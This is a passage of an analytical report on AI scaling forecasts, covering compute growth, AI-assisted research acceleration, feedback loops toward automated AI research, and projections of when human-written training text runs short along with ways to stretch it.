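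The same figures give a rough idea of what happens if compute grows more slowly. The table also includes estimates for the 50% time horizon, based on the slope from the Llama and Qwen check.

| Annual growth in training compute | If methods slow in proportion to compute | If methods keep improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | 15 points a year; horizon doubles every 8 months | the same |
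| 1.55-fold | 5 points a year; every 22 months | 10 points a year; every 12 months |
| 1.4-fold | 4 points a year; every 29 months | 9 points a year; every 13 months |

If improvements in methods depend on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the index would rise more slowly than the 6 to 8 points a year it gained before reasoning models. If methods keep improving regardless of compute, progress would slow by about a third but still be faster than in 2023. To keep the index rising by 14 points a year with compute growing only 1.4-fold, methods would have to improve about sixfold a year instead of threefold.

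The estimate of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute may be too high, because it comes from comparing different models, and those with more compute may also have had better methods. If methods improved tenfold a year, that alone would raise the index by 15 points a year, and almost none of its growth would be due to compute. The table also assumes that developers can find enough suitable data for the larger models.

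In its original paper on the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR took a position between the two columns. It expected limits on compute to slow growth in the horizon somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown.

### Can AI systems do the research?

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out research labour. When they add human researchers as a check, halving compute growth cuts growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation uses 1.6-fold annual growth in OpenAI's staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold annual staff growth at frontier laboratories. With those rates, the same formula gives a cut of 35% to 40%.

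AI labour can grow much faster than human staff. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If these agents can do the work of researchers, methods could improve faster even as compute growth slows.

The best evidence that this has begun is the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think these factors could explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae, but stresses that this number is very uncertain.

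If Anthropic's earlier pace was close to the industry's 14 points a year, AI assistance would be adding about 10 points a year. That is more than the loss of about 6 points in the table's right-hand column and nearly as much as the loss of 11 in the middle column. So AI-led research could in principle make up for most of a compute slowdown. But Anthropic achieved this gain while its compute was growing quickly, and its research agents also need chips.

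Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, partly because publishing it could give other developers a roadmap, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The acceleration is also hard to see in public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that those models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, and that ruling this out requires looking at the unreleased models.

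### Would the feedback sustain itself?

More capable models can help researchers find better methods, and those methods produce still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress without any growth in compute or staff. In their simplest calibration, the loop has three links, and their product must exceed one:

- the improvement in methods from a given increase in research effort
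- the increase in research effort from a more capable model
- the increase in capability from better methods

They set the first link at about 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5 ECI points per e-fold increase in compute, which is equivalent to 15 points per tenfold increase. The second link must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

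To estimate how strong this feedback is, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period found no conclusive productivity gain from AI. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham's team considers very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, compounded. Feedback of that strength speeds up progress, but the acceleration fades unless compute, staff or other inputs keep growing.

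Newer figures look closer to the threshold. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model in October 2026 estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. A doubling would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. But the estimates came from informal polls, and METR regards them as very weak evidence. Even if individual employees work faster, the whole company's research may not speed up by the same amount.

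Whitfill co-wrote both this paper and the compute forecast. In a note for METR (2026), he and Cunningham wrote that they know of several ways an acceleration might fade, but have no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why better methods may still need compute

Developers use far more compute on experiments than on training their final models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If AI agents produce ten times as many ideas but the company has no more chips to test them on, progress may barely accelerate. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

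Some methods also work best in very large models. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining methods improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Part of the apparent progress in methods may therefore come from growing compute, and that part would shrink when compute growth slows. This is the best argument for the table's middle column.

AI agents may also run out of easy improvements. METR tested six models on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made 82 improvements, which together sped up training 33-fold. Each model could spend up to $10,000 trying to improve a highly optimised version, but The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. People needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, and they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

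Cunningham and colleagues describe how gains of this kind can speed up progress only temporarily. If the code that runs a model uses its chips at 50% efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. If AI speeds up only one part of the training process, the remaining parts eventually determine the pace.

Judgment may be one of those remaining parts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities still grow exponentially. But when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Even so, the newest models are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while those of a year ago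 were clearly below it.

OpenAI's data from its own research work support the same conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models complete at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. That test involved choosing the next step in an existing project, which is probably easier than designing a good evaluation from scratch.

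Researchers also disagree about whether better methods could relieve a shortage of data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", such as better filtering of text and more spending on data for later training stages. If he is right, a shortage of good data would also slow progress in methods. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues concluded that most new methods let a model learn more from the same data, which would make the shortage less serious.

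### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, mainly because he thinks developers are using up the easiest ways to apply more compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That is far more than the 64-fold increase in the Chinchilla example, probably because the 64-fold figure excludes the loss that no model can avoid. With either figure, steady gains require compute to keep multiplying.

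Reasoning models offered a way around this for a time. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. In early 2026, Ord thought reinforcement learning compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Once it makes up most of a training run, it can grow only as fast as the run does. Developers can also let a model think for longer on each problem, but this makes every answer more expensive, and benchmarks that ignore cost don't show the added expense.

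Ord's argument fits the acceleration after 2024 well, and it explains why that pace might not last even if compute keeps growing. Continued progress in 2026 does not contradict it, because he expected little slowing that year. His view that the expansion of pretraining had stalled is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's pretraining loss, which began to fall much faster in 2026. Ord allowed that new ideas could restore the old methods or create something new to scale. OpenAI's figures may be an example of this, but they cover one company for less than a year.

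### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR asked a panel whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) put it at 8%. If the ECI keeps responding to effective compute as it has, a tripling would make the index rise about three times as fast as before.

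Those probabilities now look low, at least for a single company. Anthropic's estimated acceleration reached 1.9 by October 2026, more than two years before the deadline, and METR's range extends to 3. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated the change, expecting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Some people in the field expect far more progress. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives median dates of the end of 2028 for the automation of AI research and the end of 2029 for AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of current intellectual work.

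None of these forecasts covers the 2030s directly, but their dates affect what to expect in that decade. If AI systems take over most research by 2028 or 2029, compute will still be growing quickly, and any later slowdown would come when research is already much faster. If automation comes several years later, developers will have to find better methods with slowly growing compute and mostly human staff, and progress could fall towards the 4 or 5 points a year in the table's middle column.

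## When will human-written text run short?

If training datasets keep growing as they have, developers will probably use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median estimate. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) projects this from estimates of how much text people have made public and how quickly demand for it grows. The date depends heavily on how many tokens the largest models need, which is still uncertain.

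### How much text there is

Nobody has a full count of the web, so the researchers estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each appears in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google finds 250 million pages with it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also about 250 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

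An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. With these central values, the estimate is roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues based their upper limit on the number of internet users rather than the number of web pages. They used statistics from the large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled this figure to the number of internet users in every other year and added up the years. The total includes social media posts and private messages that search engines cannot reach.

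| Stock of text | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion tokens | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

The estimate for the indexed web is rough. It uses result counts from Google's programming interface, which are about twice those on Google's search page. It also assumes that the sample of pages, taken from Common Crawl, resembles the whole web. About 45% of Common Crawl is in English, but one survey puts the English share of the web at only 20%. If the survey is right, the stock could be 2.25 times as large as estimated.

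Epoch AI used similar figures in its 2024 feasibility study: about 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, 100 trillion in existing collections, and up to 3,000 trillion including private text. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because Villalobos and several of his co-authors work at Epoch AI and the study summarises their results. According to the study, a developer that used the entire indexed web once, at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, could train a model with about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

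Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding the large stock of private text from social media and instant messages to the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Competing companies hold this text, much of it is probably low quality, and training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more would also be hard, since ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

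### From raw text to usable text

Developers discard much of the text they collect, but they can train on the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to use after duplicates are removed, and that training on it repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. With middle values of about 20% and four times, the two adjustments nearly offset each other, reducing 510 trillion raw tokens to an effective stock of about 400 trillion.

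They expect the raw stock of text to grow by no more than 10% a year. Google's index has not clearly grown over the past decade, perhaps because between 2% and 16% of web links stop working each year, or because Google drops low-value pages.

### When demand catches up

The projection of demand gives equal weight to two methods. One extends the past trend in the size of training sets, which grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate they would reach 400 trillion a little over four years later.

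The other method works from training compute. Compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r. Substituting this into the first equation gives C = 6D²/r, and therefore:

D = √(rC/6)

Villalobos and colleagues set r at 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which *Slowdown After 2028* projects for the training systems of 2028, then needs √(20 × 5 × 10²⁸ / 6), or about 410 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the effective stock.

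Demand for data grows so quickly that even large errors in the estimated stock change the date by only a few years. The top of the interval for the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but datasets growing 2.4-fold a year become 16 times larger in a little over three years. Villalobos told Nature that even ten times as much data would allow only around three more years of scaling.

A slowdown in compute growth would matter much more. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed and compute grows 3.55 times a year, training needs almost twice as many tokens each year. If compute grows only 1.4 times a year, the number of tokens needed rises by 18% annually and takes about four years to double. So if spending levels off in 2028, before text runs out, the shortage could arrive several years later than projected and worsen slowly.

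Progress from pretraining would also continue for a time after developers had used all the text, because they could still build larger models. Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate the gain from adding parameters alone if the supply is fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The gain is at most what 100 times as much compute would normally give, and reaching it takes between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute. They expect progress to continue this way, at a slowing rate, for three to six years before it plateaus. That estimate assumes that compute grows quickly. If it grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.55 a year, even a hundredfold increase would take more than a decade.

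### Why smaller models use up text sooner

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This wastes some training compute, but the resulting model is cheaper to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio.

A model trained on five times as many tokens per parameter with the same compute needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues consider this fivefold overtraining a reasonable guess for frontier models. Text would then run short about a year earlier, at training runs of around 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁸.

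They based the guess on a simple model of a developer who divides a fixed amount of compute between training and serving customers. If lower prices attract little extra demand, the Chinchilla ratio is close to the most profitable choice. If they attract a lot, it is more profitable to train a smaller, cheaper model on more text. Under some assumptions, the best amount of overtraining rises with compute and reaches about a hundredfold at the scale of GPT-4. In practice, developers overtrain their largest models less, because the wasted compute would be so expensive.

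### How much more text sparse models need

Many sparse models are mixture-of-experts models. These contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component that selects a few experts for each token. The model's active parameters are those in the selected experts and in the parts of the model that every token passes through.

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models like these with different degrees of sparsity. For the same compute, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best had more parameters overall but fewer active ones, which left compute for more tokens. The sixfold need for tokens that Nesov cites is his reading of one of their charts, for models that use one in 32 of their experts. For models that use one in eight, he reads a threefold need. Multiplying the 40 tokens per parameter measured for Llama 3 by these figures gives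 about 240 and 120 tokens per parameter.

The table applies the formula to three sizes of training run, with N now counting only active parameters.

| Training run | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (Nesov's estimate for 2026) | 115 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (Nesov's estimate for 2028) | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
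| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (feasible by 2030, according to Epoch AI) | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

At 240 tokens per parameter, the largest training run of 2026 would need the entire effective stock, and the largest run of 2028 would need more than three times as much. The choice of ratio alone can therefore move the shortage from 2028 to 2026.

But nobody has tested a ratio of 240 near this scale. Abnar and colleagues' training runs used between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP each, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 50 million times larger than their largest. Their formula for the loss of sparse models explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68% in a separate group of models with 98% sparsity, which is close to the level in Nesov's example.

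The direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also found that the best number of active parameters falls as sparsity rises, and this held at all five compute budgets it examined.

A developer who is short of text can also choose a less sparse model. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that sparsity helps with tasks that rely on memorisation, while performance on reasoning tasks peaks near 20 tokens per parameter and declines when there is too little text for the model's size. It concluded that denser models preserve reasoning better when data is limited. An extremely sparse model might therefore ideally use the 1,400 trillion tokens in 2028, while a denser model would need less text but lose some of the compute savings.

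### How much text developers use today

The largest datasets that developers have disclosed are far smaller than any of these figures. In 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and Meta reported 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, according to *Slowdown After 2028*. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a dataset of more than 32 trillion tokens in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

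DeepSeek trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, so it barely needed to repeat any text. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, or about one in 33, which is the kind of sparsity Nesov had in mind. It received about 670 tokens per active parameter, almost three times his ratio, and the smaller V4-Flash received about 2,500. Demand for text can therefore far exceed what the Chinchilla rule suggests, though such ratios may not give the lowest loss, since DeepSeek may have overtrained both models to make them cheaper to run.

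V4-Pro needed only about 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A developer with hundreds of times as much compute could not keep V4-Pro's ratio of 670 tokens per parameter for long. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need almost 670 trillion tokens, more than the median estimate for the whole indexed web before filtering.

Disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than the projection assumed. Growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would give about 58 trillion in 2026, but Meta reported 40 trillion. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the companies with the most compute rarely publish the size of their datasets. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so their counts are not strictly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for a model designed partly for Korean, gives 12.5 trillion tokens, but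 says the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compared.

### Have developers reported a shortage?

Developers have acknowledged the problem but have said little about whether it already limits them. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. Nature reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly recognised the issue and suggested that they could work around it. The sources OpenAI listed included synthetic data, material from paid trainers and non-public data obtained through partnerships. Villalobos did not think anyone at the large companies was panicking, but Shayne Longpre, who leads a group that audits AI datasets, strongly suspected that the shortage was already having an effect.

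Some researchers now treat the shortage as a fact. Yu and Xiong (2026) write in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* that data is replacing compute as the main limit on pretraining. They expect the next generation of frontier models to have about a tenth of the text it would ideally use. They base this estimate on the Chinchilla rule and earlier projections, including the one by Villalobos and colleagues, so it does not show whether any developer has reached the limit. They also argue that the text developers already have is underused rather than exhausted.

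The other major change since the projection is that developers now put more effort into reinforcement learning, which needs comparatively little human text. Nature noted this shift in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Developers seldom reveal how they divide compute between training stages, so it is hard to say how far the shift has gone. In early 2026, Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, which implies that pretraining still used most of the compute then.

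Pretraining has not stalled either. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026, which would be surprising if a lack of text were already holding the company back. But better methods or synthetic data could have made up for a shortage of human text.

### Does more text still contain anything new?

All of these estimates count tokens, and a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* objects that token counts overstate how much a model can learn from the text. Twenty explanations of the same equation in different words may teach a model little more than ten explanations read twice. Similarly, descriptions of 10,000 different churches may all teach it the same lesson about how to work out a building's purpose. If so, very large datasets already contain much hidden repetition, and training on them several times would help less than experiments on smaller datasets suggest.

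Nesov replies that scaling laws already include this effect, because researchers fit the formulas to real text, which is redundant. The formulas therefore show each additional token helping less than the one before. Under the Chinchilla formula, doubling the amount of text reduces the part of the loss caused by limited data by only about 18%. But the gains continue as long as the text is new, even if it is unoriginal.

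Another commenter says they might continue because the world contains a huge number of things that people rarely write about, and a model needs to see each of them several times to learn it. A fact that appears once in every trillion tokens would appear about 15 times in Llama 3's training data, but about 500 times in 500 trillion tokens. More text therefore helps with rare subjects even if it contains no new ideas. DeepSeek appears to have had a similar aim when it built a larger multilingual collection for V4, which it says improves the model's grasp of less common knowledge from different cultures.

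The answer about rare facts is persuasive if text quality stays constant, but the same commenter points out that the usual scaling laws also assume constant quality. They describe what happens when a developer adds more text from the same source. In practice, developers are likely to use the best text first and then turn to worse material. The next 100 trillion tokens could therefore help less than the scaling laws predict, and developers might notice falling returns well before they had used every available page. Nesov adds that poor new text can do more harm than repeating good text too often. In one experiment he cites, training twice on the better half of a dataset gave better results than training once on all of it.

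## How far can existing text be stretched?

Developers can get more out of existing text by training on it several times, changing how models learn from it, or having a model rewrite it. Villalobos and colleagues already assumed that repetition makes web text worth three to five times its size. Experiments support roughly that range for plain repetition. Other methods have stretched text further, but mostly in small models and often using far more compute.

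### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some on fresh text and some on repeated passes over smaller datasets. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters used the same compute, but one trained once on 178 billion tokens and the other trained four times on 44 billion. The model that repeated its text ended with a loss only 0.5% higher.

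The team fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

F = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and F is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value, and was about 15 in the experiments. When R is small, repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, F approaches a limit of about 16 times U.

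| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the unique text |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 64 | 15.8 times |

Training a model of a given size on the same text sixteen times takes four times as much compute as training on it four times, but substitutes for less than three times as much new text.

The formula overestimates the benefit of long training runs because it leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training documents and gets worse at predicting new ones. Some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models got worse partway through 44 passes over their training data, and the formula underestimated their final loss.

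Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the third term, but each extra pass also adds a penalty in the fourth. This penalty grows with the number of parameters (N) per unique token, because larger models memorise text more easily. The team estimated the constant P by training hundreds of models. In a more detailed version of the formula, each further pass adds a larger penalty than the last.

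This changes the advice for a developer with little text. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the older formula gives an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes through the data, while the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger had a lower perplexity, another measure of prediction error calculated from the loss (17.7 against 19.3). They attribute the disagreement between the formulas to the Chinchilla constants, which the earlier team had taken from someone else's experiments. When they estimated the constants from the earlier team's own models, the two analyses agreed.

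A few passes are probably still safe at the frontier. A developer who makes four passes and keeps to 20 training tokens per parameter has five unique tokens per parameter, the same as in the 8.7-billion-parameter experiment. If the simple penalty is right, repetition would add about as much loss in a much larger model as it did in that experiment. The added loss would matter somewhat more in the larger model, which has less avoidable loss. But Lovelace and colleagues fitted their formula to models with at most 1 billion parameters and 16 passes. They tested its recommendations on a few models with up to 5 billion parameters, and they cannot confirm that it holds at frontier scale.

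### Using compute to learn more from the same text

Developers can reduce overfitting with stronger weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual value cut the repetition penalty by about 70%. Strong weight decay makes a model worse when none of its text is repeated, and helps only after enough repetition. With 250 million unique tokens, the usual and tenfold values performed about equally at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the tenfold value reduced perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

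Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with only 200 million training tokens but unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and the lowest they reached was 3.75. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual value, the loss kept falling as models grew, and extrapolating the trend gave 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

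Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, gave better results. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each beat the projected limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns different patterns in the text, so the averaged predictions draw on more patterns than any one model learned.

With infinitely many models of infinite size, the projected loss is 3.17. The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This figure is partly extrapolated, but five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the ordinary method trained on 3.75 times as much text.

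Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member must process every token. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. The loss fell even when a single model generated text for another of the same size. The generated text contained no facts from outside the original 200 million tokens, so the gain must have come from better use of those tokens.

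They also tried the approach on a more practical task, giving a 3-billion-parameter model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with standard settings. Much of the gain came from changing the settings, since a smaller batch size alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

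With 100 million tokens, the recipe from Lovelace's team reaches its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute then makes the model worse. One cause is that the recipe uses the same weight decay for every model, although larger models and more repetition of the data require more. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) adjusted weight decay and added ensembles, which lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much. The extra compute therefore helped, but the improvement was fairly small.

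The best way to divide compute also depends on the price of text. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) offers another formula for repeated data and finds that developers should buy less text and make more passes over it as its price rises.

If the fivefold saving held at the frontier, it would add to the gain from ordinary repetition, because the comparison already includes repetition. Kim and colleagues found similar savings at every dataset size they tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted trends suggest the savings would persist at larger sizes. But frontier datasets are more than 10,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

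Even a fivefold saving would not last long while compute grows quickly. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, as Villalobos and colleagues assumed, the saving would cover less than two years of growth. If compute grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, demand for text would rise much more slowly and the saving would last about ten years.

These methods need the most compute in the situation where they would last longest. Under the Chinchilla rule, 200 million tokens call for a model with 10 million parameters. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters for 16 passes each, as Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests, takes more than 10,000 times as much compute as training that one small model. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, a developer would wait 27 years for such an increase. Smaller ensembles and better weight decay are more realistic, but they would save less text.

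### How rewriting works

To rewrite an existing document, a program sends it to a language model with an instruction, such as to turn the page into a list of questions and answers. The developer may filter out obvious failures before mixing the new documents with original ones and training on both.

Suppose the original is a cyclist's rambling web page about repairing a puncture. A table might list each kind of damage with its cause and remedy. An FAQ might include the question "Why does my new inner tube keep going flat?" with the answer "A thorn is still stuck in the tyre." A tutorial would put the steps in order, from taking off the wheel to pumping up the tyre.

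All three versions contain much the same facts, but the model being trained has to predict them from different context. In the original, the thorn may appear halfway through a story about a wet Sunday. In the FAQ, it comes right after a question about the problem. Rewriting can also remove advertisements and clumsy prose, so more of each document is worth learning.

The rewriting model may also add information. If the cyclist never mentioned tyre pressure, the tutorial might include a figure the model learned elsewhere. That would help if the figure were right, but ordinary rewriting has no verifier to catch a wrong one.

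### How much of the text should be rewritten?

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages either in the style of a good encyclopedia or as a question-and-answer conversation.

Models trained only on rewritten text did no better than models trained on the original web pages. But at larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original text alone.

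A more detailed search found that the best share of encyclopedia-style text was consistently about 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in the smallest experiments towards 30% in the larger ones.

The team also had a model write new textbook chapters from keywords rather than existing documents. Training on these chapters alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages. In small experiments, the best share of textbook material was below 5%, though it increased with scale. The textbook results resembled model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that training on model output can cause, but the rewritten pages showed no such decline.

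Larger models were not reliably better at rewriting text. Text from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from the 3-billion-parameter model. But the 70-billion-parameter model produced worse encyclopedia-style text than the 8-billion-parameter model, and about equally useful questions and answers. Kang and colleagues tested this only by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for a frontier model that could learn more from a better rewriter.

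A frontier developer would probably gain less than this speed-up. The original pages came from an unfiltered web collection, which left more room for improvement than the heavily filtered text that frontier developers already use. The benefit may also shrink in larger models. When the team extrapolated its results to larger sizes, models trained only on rewritten text fell behind those trained on web pages, and a mix with two-thirds rewritten text became slightly worse than one with one-third.

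### Does rewriting stop working in large models?

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting answers. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimate how much a repeated or rewritten token is worth compared with a fresh one. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U + η × X)^b

U is the number of fresh tokens, and X is the number of extra tokens made by repeating or rewriting them. The value of an extra token relative to a fresh one is η, which is 1 if the two are equally useful and 0 if the extra token is worthless.

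The experiments showed that η falls as a developer adds more extra text, so the total benefit levels off. The ceiling is R*, the same quantity that Muennighoff and colleagues had put at 15 for all models. Qin and colleagues let it vary:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ

If R* is 2, even an unlimited number of repeated or rewritten tokens can add no more than twice the original text. K, ρ and σ are constants that the team fitted separately for each method. The exponents ρ and σ are negative for both methods, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as they get more fresh text per parameter. It falls much faster for rewriting, where ρ is −1.5 and σ is −1.3, than for repetition, where both are about −0.4.

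The table shows the ceilings that these constants imply at 20 fresh tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Most that repetition can add | Most that rewriting can add |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 8 times the original text | 7 times |
| 600 million | 4 times | 0.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 times | 0.03 times |

On this projection, rewriting becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters, and repetition would also be worth much less than developers have assumed.

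Both projections go well beyond the evidence, since the largest model in the experiments was less than a tenth of that size. Qin and colleagues tested how well the formula extrapolates by fitting it to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of larger ones. The typical error was about 8%, which is small for a twentyfold increase in size but large compared with the effects in dispute.

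The 8.7-billion-parameter model from 2023 provides a rough outside check on the formula. By my calculation from the fitted constants, four passes over its 44 billion tokens should have raised its loss by about 2% compared with fresh text, but the measured increase was 0.5%. The two teams used different text and training settings, but the comparison suggests that the formula overestimates the harm from repetition in larger models.

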